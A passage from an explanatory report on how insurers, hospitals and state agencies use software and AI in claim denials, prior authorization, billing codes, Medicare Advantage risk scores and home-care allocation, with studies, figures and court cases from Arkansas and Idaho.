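In the preventive care study, doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of denied claims. Suppose a billing specialist costs $60,000 a year and can contest 3,000 denials in that time. A hospital with 3,000 denials would pay $20 to contest each one, but a small practice with 300 would pay $200 each if it hired the same specialist, so it will probably leave the work to a receptionist or let most denials go.

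Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, compared safety-net providers, who treat the most low-income patients, with all others. They defined safety-net doctors as the 20% of doctors with the highest share of Medicare patients who also have Medicaid, and defined safety-net hospitals similarly. Their data covered 234 million claims from 2019, worth $34.2 billion at Medicare prices. The table shows shares of that spending.

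| Type of care | Provider | Denied at first | Share of denials later paid | Denied in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' services | Safety-net | 13.6% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| Doctors' services | Other | 9.2% | 51.3% | 4.5% |
| Hospital stays | Safety-net | 18.3% | 64.0% | 6.6% |
| Hospital stays | Other | 14.7% | 70.7% | 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient care | Safety-net | 13.3% | 57.8% | 5.6% |
| Hospital outpatient care | Other | 12.9% | 50.9% | 6.3% |

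If safety-net doctors had won reversals as often as other doctors, insurers would have ended up refusing 6.6% of their charges instead of 7.3%. About three-quarters of the final gap between the two groups therefore comes from insurers' initial decisions. For hospital stays, slightly more than half of the gap comes from safety-net hospitals winning fewer reversals. In outpatient care, however, safety-net hospitals won reversals more often than other hospitals and ended up with fewer lasting denials.

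The gaps mostly persisted when the researchers adjusted both groups to the same mix of private, Medicaid and Medicare Advantage patients, so Medicaid's higher denial rate is not the main cause. Weinreb and Landon suggest that safety-net providers may have weaker billing departments, or too little bargaining power to negotiate longer appeal deadlines and looser rules. Their patients also move in and out of Medicaid, which leaves insurance details out of date. Or the providers may bill more aggressively and deliver more low-value care, in which case the denials would be justified. The data don't include the reasons for denials, so they can't show which explanation is right.

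Contesting denials is expensive for all providers. Weinreb and Landon cite an estimate that it costs about half of the denied revenue. Mello and colleagues think AI could help by finding the denials most likely to be reversed and drafting the appeal letters. This would lower the cost of contesting, and small practices could gain most because they would no longer need a specialist to handle appeals. But if only large hospital groups buy the tools, the gap between them and small practices will widen.

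Research described by UChicago News found that the extra work of repeated billing disputes with insurers dissuades many doctors from treating people on Medicaid. Denials therefore also harm patients who cannot find a doctor, even if they never had a request denied.

Weinreb and Landon's data included no claims for post-acute care, where denials are especially hard to contest. An older patient in a hospital bed may be too ill to read the denial letter, and the hospital wants to free the bed. Most nursing-facility denials therefore stand, although plans reverse nearly all that are appealed. Patients who stay in a nursing facility during an appeal also risk owing for each extra day, as Carol Clemens says she did.

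### Longer waits at Washington hospitals

In April 2026, Washington State's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals about the effects of Medicare's WISeR pilot. Senator Maria Cantwell's office published the results in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange were taking four to eight weeks. Hospitals had rescheduled some patients several times and were scheduling care by when approvals arrived rather than by clinical need. They had also added staff and hours to handle the requests, though the document does not give numbers.

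The University of Washington's hospitals separately reported an average wait of 15 to 20 days for a reply, against a standard of three. Almost 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal steroid injections. Hospitals also complained that only the employee who had submitted a request could track it in the online portal of Virtix, the company that reviews requests in the state, so nobody could check on it when that employee was away.

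Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, saw his neurosurgeon in February. Virtix refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the provider would not accept his money during the appeal. After the injection he could walk again.

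The senator opposes the pilot, and the survey covers only the pilot's first few months at 16 hospitals that dislike the extra work. The survey measures delays, which affect patients whether or not their requests are valid, and does not show how many refusals were wrong. But the University of Washington's figures fit the complaints in CMS's own letters to the companies.

Patients with the same Medicare coverage seem to have fared differently in other pilot states. Humata, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that it approves 88% of them immediately. EFF alleged in its lawsuit that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after people reviewed them. These figures come from interested parties, and the states may differ in which procedures their doctors request.

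### Effects on health

Joseph Levy of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 2 million first attempts to fill prescriptions for brand-name drugs without a generic version. Insurers rejected 24.3% of them in 2018 and 40.7% in 2024, according to HealthDay (2026). Over the whole period, Medicaid managed care plans rejected 49.8% and marketplace plans 48.7%, compared with 19.8% for Medicare Advantage drug plans.

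Of every 100 patients whose prescription the insurer rejected, about 39 got the drug within 90 days, 13 got a similar one and 48 got nothing of that type. Patients who got a drug started it an average of 12.2 days late. Many rejections followed the plan's rules, because the drug was not on its list or required prior authorization. New weight-loss drugs, which many plans restrict or exclude, contributed to the rise in rejections. Levy told The Baltimore Banner that a patient who went without the drug may not have needed it, or may have given up "because it was a hassle".

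Delays in heart failure treatment are harder to dismiss as avoided waste because the drugs substantially reduce the risk of death. *Prior Authorization Requirements and Prescription Fill Patterns Among Patients With Heart Failure* (Mukhopadhyay, Adhikari et al., 2026) covers two types of drug. Patients who needed prior authorization took three times as long to fill a prescription for one type and six times as long for the other, according to NYU Langone Health, where the study's leaders work. The groups needing authorization were small. HealthDay (2026) reports that they made up 12.2% of 1,243 patients for the first type and 14.3% of 1,150 for the second, or roughly 150 and 165 people. Plans that require authorization may charge patients more, which would also delay fills. The main results are about filled prescriptions rather than deaths.

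*Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* (2020) covers prior authorization for an opioid addiction treatment in Medicare drug plans. The researchers estimated that when a plan dropped the requirement, its members had 24% fewer hospital admissions and 36% fewer emergency visits. Other medical spending fell by about ten times as much as drug spending rose. When a plan added the requirement, hospital admissions went up.

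This is better evidence than a comparison of patients at one point in time, because it uses changes in plans' rules. But the hospital figures come from combining two sets of estimates, and the range for the fall in admissions nearly includes zero (0.3 to 12.1 fewer per plan per year). A plan may also change other policies in the same year. Addiction treatment is also an unusual case, since a patient who goes without it for a few days may relapse. The same delay for a knee operation would probably do less harm.

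The other study followed 19,725 Medicaid patients in Virginia and Washington. Waymark's *New Study Published in JAMA Network Open Finds Procedural Prescription Denials* (2025) reports that patients whose prescriptions insurers had rejected on procedural grounds, such as a missing authorization or an early refill, had more related emergency visits and hospital stays in the next 60 days than similar patients without a rejection. For six of the 20 drug types, their total medical spending was also $624 to $3,016 a year higher. If the link is causal, these rejections cost the payer money.

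The researchers matched patients on their medical history and background, but someone who asks for an early refill may be getting sicker or struggling to manage their medicines, and either could lead to a hospital visit. All four researchers worked for Waymark, a company that helps Medicaid patients resolve such rejections. Horný and Hoagland think it is still unclear whether denials harm health as much as higher charges to patients do.

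### Debt, and what patients and doctors report

Most evidence on the financial damage is self-reported. In a 2025 Commonwealth Fund survey of 4,589 privately insured working-age adults, 21% said an insurer had denied recommended care for them or a family member in the past year.

| Reported effect | After a prior authorization denial | After a denied claim |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed care | 41% | 30% |
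| Health problem got worse | 28% | about 20% |
| Cost the household more money | about 30% | nearly 70% |
| Medical debt still being paid off | | 43% |

About 8% of respondents reported a denied claim, so between 3% and 4% of privately insured adults have a household debt of this kind from the past year's denials. In the preventive care study, the median unpaid amount on a denied claim was $385 overall, $412 for low-income patients and $365 for high-income ones. Not all of this became debt, because doctors sometimes write off what the insurer refuses to pay.

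In a Commonwealth Fund survey, about half of the people with a denial said they had appealed, but marketplace plans receive formal appeals for fewer than 1% of denied claims. People probably remember the large, upsetting denials and may count a call to the doctor's office as an appeal, while insurers count every denied claim, including those for blood tests. People who did not appeal often thought it would make no difference, or did not know they had the right or whom to contact. The survey also does not show whether a denial made someone's health worse or whether it would have worsened anyway.

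In a survey of 997 adults with recent experience of prior authorization, patients and caregivers who got involved in the process themselves had more delays and denials, according to epocrates' *When patients step in on prior authorization, care delays rise* (2026). They may have stepped in after problems began, since few people follow up on a request that is going well.

Surveys of doctors produce the most dramatic figures, and the press often misreads them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), citing the American Medical Association, reports that 94% of patients experience delays and 78% abandon treatment. Those percentages are the shares of doctors who report delays and abandoned treatment among their patients. A typical practice handles about 40 prior authorization requests per physician each week, or 2,000 a year. A doctor who saw one patient give up in 2,000 requests could truthfully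 say that prior authorization leads to abandoned treatment. The survey is evidence that many doctors see the problem, but it cannot be used to estimate how many patients are affected.

### Testing software for unequal errors

Software trained on past decisions can be less accurate for groups that contest fewer of their denials. Suppose a developer trains a model on the plan's records for the office workers and hourly workers, after changing every reversed denial to an approval. The records still contain 64 wrongful denials of office workers and 91 of hourly workers, all labeled as correct. If anything in the files distinguishes the two groups, such as a postcode or clinic name, the model can learn to deny hourly workers more often, even though the plan's original staff made the same number of mistakes with each group.

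An insurer could test its model for bias to find out whether some groups of patients get more denials. Mello and colleagues report that many insurers do not, though they give no percentage. They also note that one large insurer has 1,000 AI tools, which they consider too many for meaningful oversight, and that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI. A doctor who notices more denials among a certain group of patients therefore usually cannot tell whether software played a part.

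A useful test would have independent clinicians read a sample of requests from each group and compare the model's errors across groups. Comparing approval rates is not enough, because groups may differ in the share of their requests that meet the rules. Checking the model against the insurer's own past decisions would miss the problem, much as an accuracy test missed the bias in the program that ranked patients by predicted cost. The insurer also needs to know which group each patient belongs to. In the preventive care study, the data supplier used names and locations to help classify patients by race, but race was still missing for 29% of visits.

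Outside researchers have less data, because the totals insurers publish do not show which patients they denied. Most claims databases contain only approved claims, according to Horný and Hoagland. Insurers' payment notices to doctors record denials and later corrections, but often omit who contested the denial and whether the patient paid the bill.

To measure who bears wrongful denials, researchers would need records that link each request, and any later reversal, to the patient's income and race. They would also need the medical files for a random sample of those requests. Even then, they would miss patients whose doctors expected a refusal and never sent a request.

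## Errors that raise payments: coding and billing

An insurer that keeps the money it doesn't spend has little financial reason to correct wrongful denials. Doctors and hospitals that earn a fee for each service likewise have little financial reason to correct bills that are too high. Suppose insurers pay a clinic $90 for an ordinary visit and $130 for a complex one. If the clinic's software bills 50 complex visits as ordinary, the clinic loses $2,000. If it bills 50 ordinary visits as complex, the clinic gains $2,000 unless an insurer checks the notes. The clinic will complain to the software supplier only about the mistakes that lose it money. Upcoding is the industry's term for billing more than the care or the patient's condition justifies.

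### How a note becomes a bill

American doctors choose a billing level for each office visit, from 1 for the simplest to 5 for the most complex. Since 2021 the level has depended on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. Moving up a level might add $10 to $40 to the payment, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, a study by the data company Trilliant Health. For a hospital stay, the insurer usually pays a set price for the patient's type of case, and a higher price if the hospital also records a complication or a second serious illness.

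The doctor's note has to support the bill. Suppose a woman with diabetes sees her doctor about a sore knee, and the doctor also changes her insulin dose. For the same work, a note that mentions only the knee might support level 3, while one that also covers the diabetes might support level 4.

Ambient AI scribes listen to the visit and draft the note. According to Advisory Board (2026), they often suggest codes that the doctor might have left out, and they may free time for more patients. Doctors like them because they reduce paperwork and burnout, but estimates of the time saved vary widely. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute held with insurers, hospitals and software companies, estimates about two hours per doctor per year. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study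 of five hospitals that found savings of 16 minutes a day.

A hospital that saves so little time may need to bill more to cover the subscription. Suppliers advertise their scribes as a way to increase revenue. Ambience Healthcare, for example, said in 2025 that its scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance" (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*).

Choosing the billing level is also harder for software than it sounds. In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a system at Oracle that was over 36% more accurate than a commercial product on real visits. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the commercial product must have got at least a quarter of the levels wrong. Overall accuracy does not show whether such mistakes raise or lower the bill.

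### What happened to the bills

The strongest measurement comes from the University of California San Francisco, where doctors chose when to start using an AI scribe. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 698 doctors who adopted one and 867 who did not, over 1.2 million visits. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (the points Medicare uses to price each service) a week than expected from the comparison with non-adopters, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's prices. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week. UCSF gives these as increases of 5.8% and 2.8%. Roughly half of the extra income came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per visit.

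Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other doctors'. That is weak evidence that the higher bills were correct, because insurers rarely read the notes behind an office visit. The doctors were also volunteers at a single health system.

Other figures are larger but come from interested parties. PHTI cites a health system where a scribe raised income by $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure, but that number comes from a report on the returns from one company's product. Trilliant Health found that at six health systems with scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by seven to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But scribes became common only near the end of that period, the billing rules changed in 2021, and the analysis had no comparison group. The share of visits billed at level 4 rose by 6.5 points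 in doctors' offices generally between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase probably had other causes.

Insurers have published the main evidence on hospital stays. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims paid by Blue Cross Blue Shield plans. They compared the 10% of hospitals where complex stays grew fastest with the rest. They then looked at anemia after childbirth, a diagnosis that raises the price of a delivery and is often treated with a blood transfusion.

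| | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex stays, fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Births with anemia on the bill, hospitals where it grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Births with a transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Births with anemia on the bill, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Births with a transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

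The researchers estimate that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that a fifth of the rise came from more intensive coding without more care. They infer AI's role from the timing and suppliers' announcements, and did not compare hospitals with and without the software. Coding intensity was already rising before these tools arrived. Trilliant Health cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019.

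In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) attributed about $2.3 billion in national spending to AI-enabled coding, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. In September it estimated the cost to its own plans at $942 million over two years (LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

### Incomplete notes or inflated bills

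Hospitals and software companies say that the old notes left out work doctors had done. Trilliant Health argues that doctors billed too low because they wrote hurried notes or feared being accused of fraud, and that software following fixed rules makes fewer mistakes than people. Dai and colleagues agree that busy clinicians often omit long-standing conditions. The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, calls the insurers' accusations "unsubstantiated" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Razia Hashmi, who heads clinical affairs at BCBSA, told reporters that "there may be an element of correct coding there" but that upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

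The anemia figures give some support to both sides. In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals recorded anemia half as often as the others, so they may have been missing cases. By 2025 they recorded it one and a half times as often. About half of their increase brought them level with the other hospitals, and the rest put them above that level. The flat transfusion rate is weaker evidence than the insurers suggest, since a hospital that starts recording mild anemia correctly would not give more transfusions either.

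An audit of patients' charts is better evidence. One Blue Cross plan examined births at a hospital system whose recorded anemia had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, at least 18.8% of maternity admissions carried a wrong diagnosis and the true rate was below 4.7%, which could still exceed the original 2.9%. With the new coding, the hospitals may have recorded some cases they had previously missed, along with several false ones for each. But the insurer ran the audit itself and chose an extreme case, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

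More complete notes would raise spending even if they were accurate, because insurers and Medicare set their prices when notes were less complete. If a scribe helps a doctor bill correctly for work she has always done, the payer spends more and the patient gets the same care. According to Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, investors, insurers and providers all privately conceded that scribes increase billing intensity. But she told Axios that good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, did not yet exist. Hannah Neprash, who measured the effects of the WISeR pilot, is now leading a study of scribes using Medicare claims. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health says the study will distinguish spending on extra patients from spending due to higher bills.

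### Why Medicare pays more for sicker members

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage plan more when its members' records show more illness. It gives each member a risk score based on age and recorded diagnoses, and multiplies the plan's basic payment by that score. Without this adjustment, plans would lose money on sick members and try to avoid them. If the basic payment is $1,000 a month and a heart failure diagnosis adds 0.3 to the score, the plan receives $3,600 more a year, whatever care it pays for.

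Plans look for diagnoses by sending nurses to members' homes and by reviewing old records. Software makes the record reviews much cheaper. It can search years of notes, test results and drug lists for signs of a condition that nobody reported to Medicare, and pass the likely cases to a person who confirms the code.

Such a search can lead Medicare to overpay even if every diagnosis it adds is correct. Suppose ten members of a plan have an illness missing from their records, and ten others have the same illness on record by mistake. The errors cancel out, so Medicare pays the right total. If the plan uses software to find the ten missing diagnoses but never looks for the ten false ones, Medicare pays for ten illnesses too many. In the heart failure example, that would cost Medicare an extra $36,000 a year.

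More complete records raise Medicare's payments to plans, just as more complete notes raise insurers' payments. Medicare bases the value of each diagnosis on patients in traditional Medicare, whose doctors have less reason to record everything. To adjust for this, CMS cuts all plans' scores by 5.9%. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimated in March 2025 that even after this cut, plans' more intensive coding would add about $40 billion to Medicare's payments that year. This is not an estimate of fraud, because it includes accurate diagnoses that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have reported.

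In October 2024, HHS OIG estimated that plans received $7.5 billion for 2023 from a more suspicious group of diagnoses. These appeared only in health assessments, many of them home visits, or in record reviews linked to the assessments, and not in records of any other medical service that year.

CMS audits plans by checking reported diagnoses against medical records. In the audits it completed for 2011 to 2013, it found overpayments of 5% to 8%, and in May 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year. The Justice Department also pursues individual companies. Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to resolve allegations of fraudulent coding, according to Trilliant Health, though a settlement is not a court finding. Trilliant Health, whose customers include hospitals that have their own billing disputes with insurers, also mentions a report by the Senate Judiciary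 Committee's majority staff on the use of software to "manufacture" diagnoses.

### One patient's record, two uses

A Medicare Advantage plan uses the same medical records to report illness and to decide whether to approve care. In the example above, the plan loses $3,600 a year if it misses a diagnosis of heart failure. If it wrongly denies a $1,000 treatment, it gains about $910, on the earlier assumptions about appeals and before other costs. The plan therefore has a financial reason to accept thin evidence that a member is ill but demand strong evidence that the member needs treatment. A plan below its 85% minimum medical loss ratio has a weaker reason to do either, since it must spend most of any extra payment on care.

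HHS OIG's $7.5 billion estimate matters to patients because some members may have gone without care. For each member, either Medicare paid for an illness the person did not have, or the person apparently went a year without any recorded treatment, test or visit for a condition serious enough to raise the plan's payment. The estimate does not show how many members fall into each group, or whether the plans had refused anyone care.

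A regulator could test whether a plan applies two standards of documentation. It could identify members whose heart failure the plan reported for payment, find their requests for heart treatment that the plan refused for "insufficient documentation", and have independent doctors read the files for both the diagnoses and the refusals.

### Software on both sides

Providers also use AI to get requests approved. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, asked three language models to write letters for 45 invented but realistic patients, 135 in all. They withheld each insurer's reasons for refusing such requests, to see whether the models could anticipate them. Average scores were between 11.7 and 12 out of 12, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts.

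But the letters often lacked billing codes, the length of the authorization or an adequate follow-up plan. Insurers refuse incomplete forms, so a letter that makes an excellent medical case could still fail. These gaps look easy to fix, since a hospital's software already holds the codes. The study did not send any letters to insurers, so it can't show whether AI-written letters lead to more approvals. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested.

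Mello and colleagues surveyed this market in a January 2026 *Health Affairs* article. Xsolis' *Stanford Analysis Validates Collaborative AI Approach to Utilization Management* counts 21 tools among the article's examples. Most serve either insurers or providers, and a few connect the two. Xsolis, which sells such software, presents the article as validating its approach, but Mello and colleagues reviewed what suppliers offer online and did not test how well the tools work. They say concrete evidence of effectiveness "remains scarce".

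The article identifies a problem with software that predicts which appeals will succeed. The software learns from an insurer's past behavior, so if an insurer rejects nearly every appeal over a certain scan, the software will recommend that hospitals not appeal, even when the denials are wrong. The insurer then faces fewer appeals and gains more from each wrongful denial.

In other cases, providers file more appeals because software makes filing easier. Fawad Butt, a former data chief at UnitedHealthcare, says insurers face a "deluge of appeals" from providers whose software "keeps appealing everything" (Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*). His company sells AI to both insurers and providers. Participants in PHTI's workshop also reported "bot wars", in which automated systems multiply the messages about a single request.

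PHTI estimates that each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 in total. If AI halves the cost of a round but doubles the number of rounds, the total cost stays the same. PHTI found that AI may have made the process cheaper for individual organisations but had not reduced its total cost.

Each side can be right to buy the software even though the result is wasteful. Suppose a hospital and an insurer can each buy a $1 million tool that shifts $2 million of disputed payments in its favor. If only the hospital buys, it gains $1 million and the insurer loses $2 million. If the insurer then buys too, it cuts its loss to $1 million. Both end up $1 million worse off than if neither had bought, but either would lose another $1 million by stopping alone. Rediger calls this an "automation arms race" and thinks both sides can profit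 while total costs rise. That is possible if they pass the costs on to employers and patients.

Some shared tools avoid the contest. One, which Optum tested with the Cleveland Clinic, tells the doctor during the visit what the insurer requires. By their own figures, the companies had 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals in the pilot. PHTI doubts that such tools can yet handle cases where the doctor and insurer disagree on medical grounds.

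### Automatic lowering of billed codes

Insurers have begun to respond to higher bills by automatically reducing them, a practice called downcoding. In October 2025, Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. The San Francisco data end six months earlier, so they cannot show how much of the extra income from scribes remained under such policies.

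Downcoding usually takes too little from each payment for doctors to find it worth contesting. Rediger cites an average cost of $25 to rework a denied claim. If the visit was worth $40 more at the higher level and the doctor has an even chance of winning, contesting brings in $20 on average, $5 less than it costs. A wrong reduction will therefore usually stand. Hospitals and doctors have more power when they act together, and PHTI reports that several insurers delayed or withdrew downcoding policies after providers and state regulators objected.

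### Who pays

Patients pay some of the cost directly. Someone who owes 20% of the bill pays $8 more when a $90 visit is billed as a $130 visit. Employers and workers pay through premiums, and taxpayers pay for higher risk scores in Medicare Advantage. According to Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), the consulting firm PwC expects the cost of treating the same patient under an employer's plan to rise by 9% in 2027, the most in 17 years. PwC names AI coding tools as the fastest-rising cause, but the 9% covers all causes, including drug prices and greater use of care.

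Most participants in PHTI's workshop favoured cutting the price of visits to offset the higher billing levels. This would control spending whether the new notes are accurate or inflated, but it would also cut the income of doctors who have no scribe. Suppose half of all visits are level 3 at $90 and half are level 4 at $130, an average of $110. Scribes raise the level 4 share to 60% and the average to $114, and insurers cut all prices by 3.5% to bring the average back to $110. A doctor without a scribe, who still bills half her visits at each level, then averages $106. PHTI notes that the hospitals without AI tools tend to be small, rural and independent, and Dai and colleagues expect clinics that treat many low-income patients to lag in adopting them too.

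## Home-care hours and injury claims

Health insurers that refuse care usually keep some of the money, as do the companies that review requests under WISeR. A state agency that sets home-care hours earns no profit by cutting them. Car and home insurers profit by paying less, but the people they underpay can often sue for more than the original claim. State agencies and car and home insurers relied on software to set amounts before the current wave of AI, so courts and regulators have had time to examine it.

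### How Arkansas replaced the nurse's judgement

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays aides to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home, so that fewer of them need a nursing home. Until 2013, a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to allow, up to 56 a week for disabled adults. This account comes from *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that later sued the state. In 2013 the nurses switched to a questionnaire of more than 280 questions but still chose the hours themselves. From January 2016 they only asked the questions, and a computer program sorted each person into one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups, which determined the hours.

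About 60 of the answers affected the result. The program worked like a flowchart, so a one-point difference on certain answers could move someone to another group and reduce their care by dozens of hours a month. The method only estimates how much more care one group needs than another. Arkansas officials decided how many hours each group would get.

In defence of the change, the Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved the programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. State officials also argued that the old system allowed favouritism. Beneficiaries replied that the state had no evidence of this, but a formula does at least treat identical answers the same way.

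Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that 47% of participants lost hours, while state officials said many others gained them. Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. Seven other beneficiaries sued in state court, alleging an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Midpage's summary of the same case (2017) lists harms including missed meals, soiled clothing and a greater risk of falls.

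### Errors that appeals did not catch

Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that the company that supplied the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. At Jacobs's trial, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, found that the software had put her in a less severe group than it should have.

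Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who represented her, says the state had never projected how large the cuts would be and for more than 18 months had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked (Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026)). De Liban was opposing the state, but he learned this during the litigation, when the state had to answer his questions.

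He also counted 196 people who appealed during one period before the court's ruling. Nine of them won, an overturn rate of under 5%, compared with about 80% in Medicare Advantage. The software was miscalculating people's hours at the time, so the low rate does not show that Arkansas made few mistakes. Beneficiaries could not point out the program's errors because even the state's own staff did not understand how it worked.

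### What the Arkansas courts decided

The courts mostly ruled on what Arkansas had told people, and left open whether the hours were right. In November 2016, the judge in *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it gave her specific written reasons for the cut. She lost a separate claim that the programme had no ascertainable standards. The state rewrote its notices and went on using the algorithm.

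The seven beneficiaries in state court argued that the state had adopted the new method without properly notifying the public. In May 2018 the trial judge agreed and barred the state from using the groups for anyone until it had adopted the rule correctly. Legal Aid wanted the nurses to decide again, but federal officials told the state it could not do that, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The federal government paid about 70% of the programme's costs, so the state had a strong reason to comply. The state issued an emergency rule, and the trial judge found it in contempt of his order. The state Supreme Court reversed that finding, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

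In January 2019 Arkansas switched to a different assessment. TechTonic Justice, which De Liban founded, says in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their help before they could appeal. Some of them sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court let the case proceed because people already had a clearly established right to adequate notice (Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*).

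Arkansas settled in 2023 for $460,000 and agreed to keep paying for care during an appeal unless the beneficiary opts out, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023). In a Medicare Advantage nursing-home dispute, by contrast, the patient risks having to pay for each extra day of care.

### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for support at home. An assessor scores each person's needs, and a program calculates the budget by starting from a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state built this tool.

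Staff began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as clearly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had an identity number that matched nobody in the state's systems, and others had missing or impossible figures, including one budget of $24 million. That left 733 records the software could use, 21% of the original set. The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the records that remained after the first step.

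The state argued that 733 records were a large enough sample, but the surviving records also had to resemble the lost ones. The state's own analyst found one region substantially underrepresented because its record-keeping had changed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

State officials estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 of about 3,600. They noted that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but one person's surplus does not help another whose budget is too small. Staff used to reconsider disputed budgets by hand and raised 62% of them, but the state abolished that step, leaving only a formal appeal. Like an overturn rate, the 62% is little evidence about budgets that nobody reviewed.

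That appeal was hard to win. Officials would raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no regulation defined, and they did not explain their refusals. Hearing officers could not change a budget. A few points in the assessor's scoring booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but the state kept the booklet out of hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian to help them.

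Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes something away. He went further than the Arkansas courts by ordering the state to improve the tool and test it regularly. A manager testified that the state had always meant to test it but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. If so, the state avoided looking for errors partly because it feared creating evidence of them.

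The two sides settled in 2016, but Idaho had still not put a fair replacement in place when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state also asked to keep the manual for a new assessment secret, but the court refused, and refused again when the state asked it to reconsider (ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025)).

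### What a fixed budget changes

No official in Arkansas or Idaho kept the money from a cut, and the state kept only part of it. The federal government pays about 70% of the cost of home care in Arkansas, so the state saves about 30 cents for each dollar of care it withholds, and s in the earlier formula is about 0.3. The government also bears some of the harm, because Medicaid often pays if a cut forces someone into a nursing home.

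The later cost of nursing-home care restrains cuts less than it seems to. Suppose an hour of help costs $20 and a nursing home costs Medicaid $70,000 a year. Cutting a person from 46 hours a week to 35 would save about $11,400 a year and leave $36,400 of home care. Medicaid would keep that saving if the person stayed at home, even hungry and unwashed. The cut would lose money only if it raised the chance of a move to a nursing home by more than about 34 percentage points.

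Under a fixed budget, an error can also shift hours from some beneficiaries to others. Suppose 100 people share 4,000 hours a week, and the software gives ten of them 12 hours too few. The agency can divide those 120 hours among the other 90, giving each an extra 80 minutes. Spending matches the plan, and only the ten have reason to complain. If the software instead gives ten people 12 hours too many, the programme overspends and somebody has to explain the overspending to the legislature.

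This would explain why neither agency looked hard for people with too little care, even though nobody profited. The records don't show that officials set out to cut care. In Arkansas, careless programming and a lack of staff who understood the system explain the errors just as well. The errors tended toward too little care because a formula that overlooks an illness will usually assign too little help.

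Nebraska now faces a similar lawsuit. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the state cut Nicholas Bessey's funding by 35% after a new assessment, although his condition had not improved (National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*). They allege that the state used secret criteria and did not explain the cut.

### How Colossus puts a price on pain

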